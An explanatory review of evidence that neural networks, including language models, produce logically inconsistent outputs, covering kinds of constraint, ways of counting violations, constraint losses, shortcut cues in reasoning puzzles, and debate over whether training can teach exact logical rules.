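# Do neural networks violate basic logical constraints? The evidence on consistency failures in deep models

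## What it means for a network to break a logical rule

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts to fit examples. Networks recognise objects in images, sort sentences into categories and, as language models, answer questions. They can do well on individual cases and still produce outputs that cannot all be true. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that labels objects in video from a car. The network marked a traffic light as red, and one frame later marked the same light as both red and green.

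A constraint is a rule stating which combinations of answers or labels can be true together, such as "not both red and green". A violation is a set of outputs from one model that a constraint rules out. Here the violation lies entirely in the second frame, because a light can change colour between frames.

### From scores to labels

For each object it finds, the detector computes 41 scores between 0 and 1, one for every label it can give, such as "pedestrian", "crossing" or "red traffic light". It outputs every label whose score exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. With that threshold, if red scores 0.8 and green scores 0.6, the detector outputs both.

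The scores come from training. People supply examples with the correct labels, and the training procedure runs the network on them, measures how far the scores are from the labels, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the gap. The usual measure of the gap is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, summed over examples. A probability of 0.9 for the correct answer gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Where a network has many independent labels, the correct answer for each label is yes or no, and the loss has one term per label. If the light is red, the scores above give a loss of −log 0.8 = 0.22 for red and −log(1 − 0.6) = 0.92 for green. The green term is large because green is the wrong answer for this picture, and the loss has no additional term for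 predicting red and green together.

A classifier that must choose one label from a list cannot make this mistake. Its scores add up to 1 and it picks the label with the highest score, so no object ever receives two labels. A pretrained language model, which has learned only to predict text, goes through the same kind of training, with the word that actually came next as the correct label. It chooses each next word in a similar way, but this does not prevent it from giving incompatible answers to two separate questions.

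### Consistency and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of single outputs that match the correct answer. Consistency means that several outputs together obey the logical constraints, whether or not each output is correct. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) calls a prediction incorrect if it disagrees with the known truth, and a group of predictions inconsistent if it breaks a known rule.

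A detector that labelled every traffic light red, and only red, would never break the rule about red and green, but it would mislabel every green light.

The converse case comes from chess. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays better than any human, on pairs of equivalent positions, such as a board without pawns and the same board rotated. The engine's estimate of a player's chance of winning changed by as much as 69% within a pair. At least one of the two estimates must be wrong, although no human can say which. Gaps this wide are rare. In a test of 200,000 generated positions, the estimate changed by more than a quarter of the engine's scale in fewer than one in a thousand.

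High accuracy limits how inconsistent a model can be, but an accurate model can still contradict itself often. *BECEL* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2022), a set of consistency tests for language models, illustrates this with ten yes-or-no examples. A model gets eight of the ten right. The tester then swaps the order of the two texts in each example, which should leave the answer unchanged, and the model again gets eight right. If the two mistakes fall on different examples each time, four of the ten have conflicting answers, so the model is 80% accurate and 40% inconsistent. None of the answers conflict if the mistakes fall on the same examples. In an actual test, reported in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but scored 60.3% for consistency across families of reworded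 questions.

Researchers use "consistency" in more than one sense, so published figures need to be read with some care. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) follows a tradition of counting a model as consistent on a bundle of related questions only if it answers all of them correctly. One bundle asks which of two plant genera has more species, and then which has fewer. A model that got both answers wrong would fail the bundle even though it had not contradicted itself.

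### Kinds of constraint

The simplest kind of rule is exclusion, which says that two labels cannot both apply. Implication requires one label wherever another appears. In *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022) give the example of an image classifier that must label anything it calls a shark a fish as well. The classifier breaks this rule only when it labels an image a shark but not a fish. Any image it doesn't label a shark satisfies the rule automatically, which has a large effect on violation counts.

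Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. The language model LLaMA-2 70B broke this rule when it answered "true" both to whether an albatross is an organism and to whether an albatross is not an organism. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, includes this example.

Symmetry and transitivity are properties of relations, and much of the evidence on them comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Contradiction is symmetric: if "the shop is open" contradicts "the shop is closed", the second sentence also contradicts the first. Entailment is not symmetric, since "a dog is asleep" entails "an animal is asleep" but the reverse does not hold. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested language models on mathematical sentences and found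 that about one in ten contradictions held in only one direction. Human annotators did worse in an earlier study that used different sentences.

Transitivity means that if a relation holds between each item in a chain and the next, it also holds between the first and the last. For example, if one event comes before a second and the second comes before a third, the first comes before the third. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tests models on chains of relations in time, space and kinship, which combine by equally simple rules (a father's father is a grandfather).

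A patient's chance of developing diabetes within five years cannot exceed their chance of developing it within six, so predicted risk should never fall as the time horizon lengthens. Giunchiglia and colleagues, in the same paper as the traffic light, trained separate models to predict this risk for each horizon from one to ten years, using health records from a large British study. With neural networks, the predicted risk fell at least once across the ten horizons for over 99% of patients, compared with around 20% for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. These percentages include any patient with a single dip, so they measure how common the fault is but not how serious it is.

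Finally, a network can break the rules of probability, the most familiar of which is P(A) + P(not A) = 1. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that gives a 50% chance to Donald Trump's election and a 70% chance to someone else's. Anyone who could sell a one-dollar bet on each outcome at those odds would collect $1.20, pay out $1, and keep 20 cents whoever won. Paleka and colleagues base their measure of inconsistency on this guaranteed profit. Because a forecaster's answers vary from run to run, they record a failure only when the mismatch is at least about as large as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. A forecaster can satisfy the negation rule perfectly without providing any useful information, by answering 50% to every question.

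### Where the outputs come from, and what the rule rests on

The network computes the scores for the red and green labels in the same pass, as parts of one output, so an engineer who knows the rule can add a constrained output, a final step or layer that changes any forbidden combination into a permitted one. The albatross answers came from two separate questions. The model's second answer need not depend on its first, and the contradiction is found only if someone notices that the questions are related and asks both. A final filter on single answers doesn't help in that case, but an engineer can still change the training, for instance by adding a constraint loss, a term that grows as the outputs move further from satisfying a rule.

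Constraints also differ in how firmly they hold. A statement and its denial cannot both be true because of what "not" means, and no discovery could change that. The rule that a traffic light cannot be both red and green depends on how people build traffic lights, and it is awkward to state for a signal that shows a red disc beside a green arrow. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), whose *ROAD-R* study is the source of the traffic-light example, kept only rules that the human labels in their videos always obeyed. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because pedestrians often cross elsewhere.

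Many examples mix logic with commonsense knowledge. Cheng and colleagues report that Macaw, a question-answering model, agreed that a magpie is a bird and that a bird has wings, but denied that a magpie has wings. These answers are contradictory if "a bird has wings" means that every bird has them. But people also use such sentences to describe what is typical, and a model could agree that birds can fly and that a penguin is a bird, yet correctly deny that a penguin can fly. Other rules hold for one task but not another. Jang and colleagues point out that negating a sentence about a footballer's new contract reverses its meaning but leaves its topic, sport, unchanged. When a model breaks a truth of logic, at least one of its answers must be wrong whatever the facts are, but when it breaks a piece of commonsense knowledge, we can only be as sure of an error as we are of that knowledge.

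### Two ways of counting

Most constraints have an "if" part and a "then" part, and Li and colleagues define two rates for them:

- Global violation rate = cases in which the model breaks some constraint ÷ all cases tested.
- Conditional violation rate = cases in which the model breaks some constraint ÷ cases in which the "if" part of a constraint holds.

One of their rules for natural language inference is that if sentence P entails sentence H, and H contradicts sentence Z, then P contradicts Z. In their example, P is "John is on a train to Berlin", H is "John is traveling to Berlin" and Z is "John is having lunch in Berlin". The "if" part holds when the model itself has labelled the first pair an entailment and the second a contradiction, so no human labels are needed. As an example, four hypothetical classifiers each label the same 100 triples of sentences.

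| Invented classifier | Triples where the "if" part holds | Triples that break the rule | Global rate | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 6% | 60% |
| B | 80 | 12 | 12% | 15% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2% | 100% |
| D, which always answers "neutral" | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined |

A is twice as good as B by the global rate but four times as bad by the conditional rate. The global rate equals the conditional rate multiplied by the share of cases in which the "if" part holds, so a model can improve its global rate by triggering the rule less often, without respecting it any better. C does this while breaking the rule every time it applies, and D gets a perfect score without ever finding a relation between two sentences. The conditional rate reveals such cases, but it doesn't show how often violations would occur in a given dataset, so Li and colleagues report both rates.

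Accuracy is a special case of consistency. A labelled example is a constraint whose "if" part always holds (whatever else is true, the answer to this item must be "entailment"), so both rates equal the ordinary error rate. Other researchers use a narrower denominator. For transitivity, Jang and colleagues count only the cases in which the model's two starting answers are correct, which excludes any chain of reasoning that begins from a mistake.

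Comparisons between different kinds of constraint need a further correction, because some rules are easier to satisfy by luck. A model that answered yes or no by tossing a coin would break a negation rule half of the time, a simple implication a quarter of the time, and a transitivity rule with two conditions an eighth of the time. Its conditional violation rate would be 50% for both the implication and the transitivity rule. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, therefore rescale their scores so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect satisfaction. On that scale, a model whose probabilities satisfy an implication at a level of 75% scores 0, because chance alone would produce that level.

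### Three views of the violations

One view is that training on examples corrects individual answers but never enforces the relations among them, so violations persist even in accurate models. Another is that violations are ordinary errors, which become rarer as models improve. A third is that many recorded violations are faults of the tests, which apply rules that have exceptions or treat two questions as equivalent when a careful reader would not.

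Each view may be right about some cases, but they lead to different predictions. If training leaves rules unenforced, a network should break even rules that all of its training examples obey, and more examples of the same sort should help little. A pretrained language model should also fail to learn from text how one statement bears on another, or how to reverse a fact it learned in one direction. If violations are ordinary errors, they should decline with scale and in reasoning models, which learn to write out intermediate steps before answering, and a model that contradicts itself should be more likely to be wrong. If the tests are faulty, removing ambiguous questions and doubtful rules should lower the violation rate. The views also differ on remedies, particularly on whether a model trained to obey some constraints will obey others that were not part of its training.

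## The view that training on examples leaves rules unenforced

An image classifier learns only from pictures and labels. Every shark in its training set may also carry the label "fish", but the training does not include the rule that a shark must always be a fish. In their 2022 survey, Giunchiglia and colleagues call most neural networks "domain-agnostic" and blame this gap for many of their shortcomings. Li and colleagues, from Vivek Srikumar's group at the University of Utah, make a similar complaint about sentence classifiers, and Richardson and colleagues extend it, with reservations, to language models.

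### What the loss leaves out

Suppose annotators have marked sentence A as contradicting sentence B. Training on this pair adds the term −log c(A,B) to the cross-entropy loss, where c(A,B) is the probability the classifier assigns to "A contradicts B". The reversed pair is a separate input, and it has no label in the datasets that Li and colleagues used. Contradiction is symmetric, but no term in the loss contains both c(A,B) and c(B,A).

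Li and colleagues derive cross-entropy itself from logic, which makes clear what it enforces. Training needs quantities that change smoothly, so they replace true and false with the classifier's probabilities, and the logical connectives with arithmetic. "X and Y" becomes the product of the two probabilities, xy. "If X then Y" becomes y/x with a ceiling of 1, so a rule counts as fully satisfied whenever its conclusion is at least as probable as its condition. The rest is short:

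1. A label is a rule whose "if" part always holds, so x = 1 and the value of the rule is y, the probability of the correct label.
2. The training set joins these rules with "and", which gives the product y₁ × y₂ × … × yₙ.
3. The negative logarithm of the product is −log y₁ − log y₂ − … − log yₙ, which is the cross-entropy.

Cross-entropy is therefore the constraint loss for one particular kind of rule, "if the label is Y, predict Y". The symmetry rule leads to a different formula. "A contradicts B if and only if B contradicts A" consists of two implications joined by "and", so its value is

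min(1, c(B,A)/c(A,B)) × min(1, c(A,B)/c(B,A)).

At least one of these factors always equals 1, and the other is the smaller probability divided by the larger. The negative logarithm of that ratio is |log c(A,B) − log c(B,A)|. This loss is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. It doesn't depend on the correct label, so it also works on unlabelled sentences.

In an invented example, two classifiers label a pair in both orders, and the correct label is "contradiction" each time. The first gives that label a probability of 0.6 in both orders. The second gives it 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other, where the remaining 0.6 goes to "neutral". Their total cross-entropy is the same, 1.02, because 0.6 × 0.6 and 0.9 × 0.4 both equal 0.36. But the first classifier predicts "contradiction" in both orders, while the second predicts "contradiction" in one and "neutral"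 in the other. The symmetry loss is 0 for the first and 0.81 for the second. So even when annotators label both orders, the consistent classifier does not get a lower cross-entropy.

A classifier that learned the correct labels perfectly would still obey the symmetry rule, because the labels obey it. The two orders also pass through the same weights, so training on one may well improve the answer to the other. The derivation establishes only that cross-entropy penalises the wrong answers in a contradiction, not the contradiction itself. How many contradictions remain has to be measured, and Li and colleagues found many in accurate classifiers.

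Nor can a constraint loss replace the labels. Li and colleagues warn that their constraint losses, used alone, can push a model towards answering "neutral" to everything, which breaks no rule. They minimise a sum instead:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ × symmetry loss + λ₂ × transitivity loss,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each rule counts. The transitivity loss has one part for each rule about triples of sentences. For "if P entails H, and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z", it is log e(P,H) + log c(H,Z) − log c(P,Z), or zero if that is negative, where e(P,H) is the probability of entailment. If the first two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 and the third is only 0.2, the loss is log(0.72/0.2) = 1.28.

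Other constraint losses interpret the rule differently. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, treat each output as the probability of an independent event. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all the combinations the rule permits. For the traffic light with scores of 0.8 for red and 0.6 for green, the forbidden combination has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the loss is −log 0.52 = 0.65. When a rule permits only one combination, as a complete set of labels does, this loss also reduces to cross-entropy.

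The same analysis applies to language models, which learn from text without labels. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, Richardson and colleagues write the statement "this token is a valid continuation of what comes before it", then join the statements with "and". If the probability of each statement is the model's probability for that token, the probability of the whole conjunction is the likelihood of the text, and its negative logarithm is the usual training loss. Training on "when driving, it is not safe to drink alcohol" therefore makes "alcohol" more probable after those preceding words, but the loss has no term that makes "alcohol" improbable after "when driving, it is safe to drink". Similarly, a sentence that states a fact in one direction adds no term for the reverse.

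Richardson and colleagues advise caution about training on rules instead of text. They measure how informative a formula is by how few combinations of true and false satisfy it. An implication between two statements allows three of the four combinations, or about 0.4 bits of information. "Exactly one of the two" allows two of them, or 1 bit. A conjunction of n statements allows one combination in 2ⁿ, or n bits, and no satisfiable formula about the same statements can be more informative. A less informative formula may therefore provide a weaker training signal, and Richardson and colleagues suggest that rules may be more useful for choosing training examples.

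Their argument for this is suggestive at best. In their formula for the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each change to the weights, informativeness appears as a multiplier, but it cancels against part of another term, leaving 1 divided by the model's current probability for the formula. Informativeness then matters only because demanding formulas tend to be improbable. The comparison also covers only formulas about the same statements, whereas a rule that connects a text to a sentence outside it adds a new statement. Moreover, Li and colleagues keep the labels and add rules to the ordinary loss. Richardson and colleagues did not train any models with such losses, so they leave the practical question open.

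### Separate scores and thresholds

Another weakness of the traffic-light detector is that it turns scores into labels by applying the threshold to each label separately. Whether a violation reveals a fault in the scores themselves depends on the threshold.

If a detector's scores are coherent probabilities and a light cannot be both red and green, the scores for red and green add up to at most 1, so they cannot both exceed 0.5. A detector that outputs both labels at a threshold of 0.5 must therefore have incoherent scores, such as 0.8 and 0.6. But suppose an engineer lowers the threshold to 0.3 so that the detector misses fewer lights. The network may reasonably give a distant light 0.5 for red and 0.5 for green. Both scores pass the threshold, so the detector breaks the rule even though its scores are coherent.

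Thresholds can also leave out a label that the rules require. Suppose that every road user must be a pedestrian, a cyclist or a car, and the network gives these labels scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The scores add up to 1, as they should, but none reaches the threshold of 0.5, so the detector reports a road user with none of the three labels.

| Rule | Scores | Threshold | Output | Are the scores coherent? |
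|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not both red and green | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.5 | both | no |
| Not both red and green | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3 | both | yes |
| Exactly one kind of road user | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5 | none | yes |
| Exactly one kind of road user | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.25 | all three | yes |

Coherent scores satisfy a simple implication such as "if shark, then fish" after thresholding, provided that both labels have the same threshold, because the score for "fish" is never lower than the score for "shark". A shared threshold can still break a rule with two conditions, such as "if A and B, then C". If A and B each have a probability of 0.6, they may occur together as little as 20% of the time, so a score of 0.2 for C is coherent. A threshold of 0.5 then gives A and B without C.

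The remedy depends on whether the scores are coherent. If they are, an engineer can keep the training unchanged and replace the separate thresholds with a search for the most probable permitted combination. For the distant light, this search would pick one colour and be wrong about half the time, but it would never output both. Making incoherent scores coherent requires a change to the network or its training. Some of the systems that Giunchiglia and colleagues survey avoid the problem by design. One predicts only the most specific labels, such as "shark", and infers the broader ones from them.

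A constraint loss doesn't always distinguish the two situations. Xu and colleagues' formula for "exactly one of n labels" adds up, for each label, the probability that it is true and all the others are false. For the road user this gives 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.448, a loss of 0.80, although the scores are coherent. With scores of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 the loss would be 0.04. Because the formula treats the labels as independent, it penalises uncertainty as well as incoherence. Xu and colleagues use this effect to make a classifier commit to a label on unlabelled pictures, but it also pushes a network to commit when it is right to be unsure.

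### Cues that stand in for the rule

A network could still learn a rule that training doesn't enforce if following the rule were the easiest way to predict the labels, but often another way is easier. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, studied this with BERT, an early pretrained language model, and a set of artificial puzzles. Each puzzle lists some facts ("Alice is smart"), some rules ("if smart and cautious, sad") and a query ("Alice is sad"). The answer is "true" if the facts and rules prove the query and "false" otherwise. The adjectives' ordinary meanings are irrelevant, so knowledge of the world doesn't help.

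BERT is large enough to solve these puzzles. Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that each layer after the first performs one step of deduction, and this version solved every puzzle that needed ten steps or fewer. They then trained BERT in the ordinary way, on puzzles of at most six steps from two generators. One generator chooses facts and rules at random and works out the answer. The other decides which adjectives are true and then chooses facts and rules to fit. Both can produce any puzzle in the set, but with different frequencies. Guessing would score about 50% on the six-step puzzles.

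| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 69.2% |
| Both kinds | Both kinds | 95.6% |
| Both kinds | Altered version of answers first | 55.2% |

The correct procedure is the same for all of these puzzles, so a model that had learned it would not fail when the generator changed. Zhang and colleagues traced part of the failure to the number of rules. More rules make a proof more likely. In the rules-first set, the answer was "true" for half of the puzzles with 38 rules but for 93% of those with 80. When they balanced the training set so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer for most puzzles, accuracy on the six-step answers-first puzzles rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. Other cues remained, and balancing even one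 combination of three cues would have required them to generate at least 56 times as many puzzles.

These figures measure accuracy, but the same cues could produce contradictions. Adding a rule to a puzzle can never make a provable query unprovable, so a model's answer should not change from "true" to "false" when a rule is added. The average length of the rules is another cue, because a rule with three conditions is harder to trigger than a rule with one. A model that relied on it might make that change after someone added a long, irrelevant rule. Zhang and colleagues did not test for such reversals, so their study supports the link between cues and violations only indirectly.

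Later work shows that the result depends on how the model is trained. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated the experiment and found the same pattern. They then trained BART, a related model that generates text, to write out whole proofs. After training on rules-first puzzles, it still got only 75% of the answers-first puzzles right, fewer than the plain classifier. A second version learned to write one step at a time, while a conventional program checked each step and updated the list of known facts. This version scored above 99.8% whichever puzzles it had trained on. Its rare mistakes included writing "courageous" where a rule said "fearless". The cues evidently lose most of their influence when each decision is small, but the program enforced part of the logic, so the network did not learn the whole procedure on its own.

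Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, dealt with the cues more directly. To build their training set, they altered puzzles slightly to reverse the answer while keeping the surface statistics nearly the same. This reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02. They trained each transformer, the type of network behind BERT and most current language models, both to answer directly and to write out its steps. With enough layers, direct answers were nearly as accurate as written steps, even on larger puzzles and on puzzles from a different generator, but proofs longer than those in the training set still required written steps. The networks were helped by tags that marked which words were facts, rules and conclusions, and subtler cues may remain in the data. Even so, the result suggests that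 Zhang and colleagues were too pessimistic about removing cues, at least for puzzles that a program can generate and alter.

The problem persists. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (August 2026) reports that, on a task of finding the deepest path, very small transformers gave valid answers to 99.8% of problems like those in training but to none of the problems with a new depth. The paper also compared answers with and without written steps on two tasks and found, as in the earlier work, that the steps nearly always helped.

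### From "not enforced" to "cannot learn"

The arguments so far support the modest claim that ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a network will follow a rule. Some researchers make the much stronger claim that networks of the usual kind, or networks trained on data, cannot learn to reason logically at all. The modest claim doesn't imply the stronger one. A network might still learn a rule from examples, just as some pupils discover a general method after seeing only worked examples.

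Kim (2025), in *Standard Neural Computation Alone Is Insufficient for Logical Intelligence*, argues that the obstacle is the layers themselves, which multiply inputs by weights, add them up and apply a simple curve. A well-known theorem shows that a large enough network of this kind can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy. Kim objects that this is not enough, because logic needs exact, discrete answers and sometimes covers unlimited domains ("for every number"). Kim proposes building layers out of smooth versions of AND, OR and NOT.

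The objection fails for rules about a fixed set of labels. An approximation that is always within 0.4 of the correct 0 or 1 becomes exact after rounding. A single ordinary unit computes AND exactly if it adds two inputs of 0 or 1 and outputs 1 when the sum exceeds 1.5, and an engineer can combine such units to compute any finite logical formula. Zhang and colleagues' BERT, whose weights were set by hand, is a much larger example. The point about unlimited domains is sounder, but rules about traffic lights or pairs of sentences of limited length don't need such domains.

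Kim's experiment is also too small to support the conclusion. Networks with about 100 weights learned the function "(x₁ or x₂) and not x₃" from 20 examples. On new examples, the ordinary networks scored between 77% and 80%, and even those with logical layers scored only about 85%. The inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, which Kim rounded to compute the correct answers, so the networks also had to learn the cut-off at 0.5 from very few points. Kim grants that large ordinary networks could approximate logical functions with enough data, but objects that this would be inefficient and hard to interpret. That may be true, but the paper's title makes a stronger claim.

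Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026) argue in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* that systems that learn from data cannot reach this level, but that a neural network built without training data can. Their test case is the syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion, such as "some lawyers are presidents; no presidents are scientists; so some lawyers are not scientists". Syllogisms have 256 forms, of which 24 are valid. To reach what the paper calls the symbolic level, a system must recognise every valid form and construct a counter-example to every invalid one.

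One of their arguments concerns how a language model chooses words. "All A are B" and "all B are C" together imply both that all A are C and that some A are C (they assume that some A exist). Both "all" and "some" can therefore correctly follow the word "therefore", but the model cannot give each a probability of 1, because the probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1. This is true, but it is weak evidence about the model's logic, because a word's probability measures how often it would come next among its competitors, not whether the conclusion is valid. If a tester asks about each conclusion separately, a model can answer "valid" both times with a probability near 1. Richardson and colleagues draw the same distinction and adjust for the number of plausible alternatives. After "a computer is not an", a small model gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055, which their adjustment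 raises to 0.58.

A second argument is that training an image network to recognise objects encourages it to fill in missing parts, whereas deduction forbids adding anything to the premises. Dong and colleagues tested Euler Net, which reads premises as pictures of coloured circles. When they gave it two pictures that each contained only a green circle, it reported that a blue circle contained a red one. The error is striking, but it comes from one design and from inputs outside the task. Extending the argument to language models relies on a looser analogy, their tendency to accept conclusions that sound believable. On properly formed but randomly drawn pictures, Euler Net began at 56% accuracy, and repeated training on its own errors raised this to 97.8%. Dong and colleagues emphasise the remaining 2.2%, but a gap after 19 rounds of training does not prove that the gap is permanent.

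They also argue that learning stops once accuracy reaches 100%, so a model that gives right answers for wrong reasons can never improve. Their evidence is a test of OpenAI's GPT-5 on all 256 forms in four styles of wording. It judged 98% to 100% of them correctly, but in the style with the perfect score, 25 of the 256 explanations were faulty. Those explanations are a real defect, but the inference from them doesn't hold, because cross-entropy is still positive when every answer is right but not certain. Training therefore continues, and developers can also train on explanations. The same figures count against the title, since a system trained on data made almost no wrong decisions.

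There is more direct evidence that training can produce an exact procedure. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes transformers trained by reinforcement learning to follow chains of 12 links, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. Although the training examples needed at most four steps, the trained networks solved every test example, including those that needed eleven, by moving along the chain one link at a time. The proof requires enough simple examples in the training data, and the task is far simpler than ordinary language. Still, the result refutes the general claim that learning from data never arrives at the rule.

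*Beyond Statistical Learning*, by György, Lattimore and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), makes the most careful version of the pessimistic case. The goal of ordinary training is a low average error over inputs like those in the training set, whereas logic requires a low error on the worst possible input. A model that is wrong on one input in a million has an average error of 0.000001 and a worst-case error of 1. György and colleagues prove that this gap can be wide even for very simple classifiers of binary inputs. Unless the learner and the data are tailored to the task, finding the exact rule can take an impractically large number of examples. They still regard exact learning as possible, and they call for training methods that aim at it.

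Their distinction applies to the proposed remedies too. A constraint loss is also an average, taken over the pairs and triples of sentences the engineer supplies, so training can reduce it almost to zero and the model can still break the rule on a pair outside that set. A constrained output guarantees that the rule holds for every input, but only where an engineer can add one.

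## The view that violations are ordinary errors that shrink as models improve

If every shark is a fish, a classifier that labels every picture correctly will never label a picture as a shark but not a fish, whether or not its training included that rule. On this view, a violation is a wrong answer that a rule exposes, and the rules don't need to be enforced separately because anything that makes models more accurate will eventually make them more consistent too.

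### How error rates limit violations

Suppose a constraint covers k answers, and the correct answers obey it. The limit follows in three steps:

1. If all k answers are correct, they obey the constraint, so a violation requires at least one wrong answer.
2. The chance that at least one answer is wrong is no greater than the sum of the chances that each is wrong.
3. If each answer is wrong with probability e, that sum is k × e, so the chance of a violation is at most k × e.

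With five answers and an error rate of 1.1%, violations can occur in at most 5.5% of cases. With two answers and an error rate of 10%, the limit is 20%. These limits hold even if the errors are not independent. Jang and colleagues' ten yes-or-no examples, with 20% errors and 40% conflicts, reach the limit exactly. Violations can be much rarer than the limit, because two wrong answers may agree.

*On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) defines error and violation so that the same limit applies to a model's probabilities. The error is 1 minus the probability of the correct output, and the violation is 1 minus the total probability of all permitted outputs. When the correct output is permitted, the violation cannot exceed the error. The definitions also allow for rules with exceptions. If the correct output breaks a rule in 3% of cases, a perfect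 model will too.

The limit applies to the global violation rate. If a rule involves three answers, each with an error rate of 3%, the global rate is at most 9%. But if the "if" part of the rule holds in only a tenth of cases, the conditional rate could be as high as 90%.

The most important assumption is that the error rate is the same on the questions used to test consistency. Accuracy scores often come from a standard test, while the consistency questions are reversed, negated or reworded. GPT-5.4-mini got 1.1% of its base questions wrong, yet scored only 60.3% for consistency across reworded versions. If its error rate had been 1.1% on every version, at most 5.5% of five-question families would have contained a conflict. Either the model makes many more errors on the reworded questions, or the test wrongly counts some answers as conflicting. The view therefore holds only if models that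 do well on ordinary questions also do well on the related ones.

### What the ordinary loss already penalises

The loss for the traffic-light detector has no separate term for predicting red and green together, but it does penalise that combination. With scores of 0.8 for red and 0.6 for green, the correct combination (red without green) has a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the permitted combinations have a total probability of 0.52. The cross-entropy splits into two parts:

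−log 0.32 = −log 0.52 − log(0.32/0.52), or 1.14 = 0.65 + 0.49.

The cross-entropy is the sum of two parts. The first is exactly Xu and colleagues' constraint loss, and the second measures how well the network picks the correct combination from the permitted ones. Neither part can be negative, so training that brings the cross-entropy close to zero must also bring the constraint loss close to zero. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that when the correct outputs always obey the rule, adding a constrained output lowers the average cross-entropy by exactly the constraint loss.

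They also show that if the most accurate model available still breaks the rule occasionally, adding a constraint loss can pull training towards a model that breaks it less often but makes more errors. If the most accurate model never breaks the rule, the added loss makes no difference in the long run, although it can help when labels are scarce. Wang and colleagues expect few violations from the most accurate model when the rule has few exceptions and the network is "expressive enough (e.g., a deep neural net) to approximate the true model". This applies to the best model the network could represent, which training does not necessarily find.

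A theorem about forecasts gives further support. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that for every incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set with a lower loss, whatever the truth turns out to be. The theorem covers a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. Take the invented classifier that gave "contradiction" a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other. The consistent classifier at 0.6 only matched it, but one that gives 0.7 in both orders has a lower loss whichever answer is correct:

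| Correct answer in both orders | Loss with 0.9 and 0.4 | Loss with 0.7 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 1.02 | 0.71 |
| Not a contradiction | 2.81 | 2.41 |

So cross-entropy favours consistency, as long as every answer has a label. If the reversed pair has no label, the network has to generalise from other examples.

This view is harder to defend for language models. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) points out that a text predictor's "correct" answer is whatever the writer wrote next, and writers disagree. Suppose half of all writers assert a claim and half deny it, and that 80% of those who assert it write formally while 80% of those who deny it write casually. A perfect predictor would then give the claim a probability of 80% after a formally worded question and 20% after a casual one. More data or a larger model would not remove the gap between these probabilities.

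The proof is simple and sound, but real text is less tidy than the proof assumes. In Dragonevskiy's tests of models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the probabilities were close to coherent within one question format. Across formats, someone betting against the model could sometimes guarantee a profit of up to 15 cents per dollar staked. The proof also covers only training on text. Developers can later train the model by rewarding true answers, and whether an answer is true does not depend on the style of the question.

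### How examples could teach an unstated rule

Every input to a neural network passes through the same weights. If the network handles "not" with one computation shared by all sentences, training on some sentences also changes its answers to others, including sentences that nobody labelled. A table of memorised answers, by contrast, contains nothing about questions outside it. Varied training favours a shared computation because memorising each answer separately becomes harder as the number of examples grows.

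Ordinary text contains evidence about logic. Someone who has just written "I have two cats" is unlikely to continue with "I don't have a cat", so a model that predicts the next sentence well needs some information about which statements conflict. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that a perfect predictor would contain enough information to tell whether one sentence entails another, if all its training text came from writers who follow certain principles of good communication. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests real models and concludes that predicting the next word is "a strong enough objective" for a language model to learn something about entailment, if not everything, although the statistical pattern it found was mostly the opposite of what the theory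 predicts. These findings are compatible with Dragonevskiy's objection, because writers can each be consistent and still disagree with one another.

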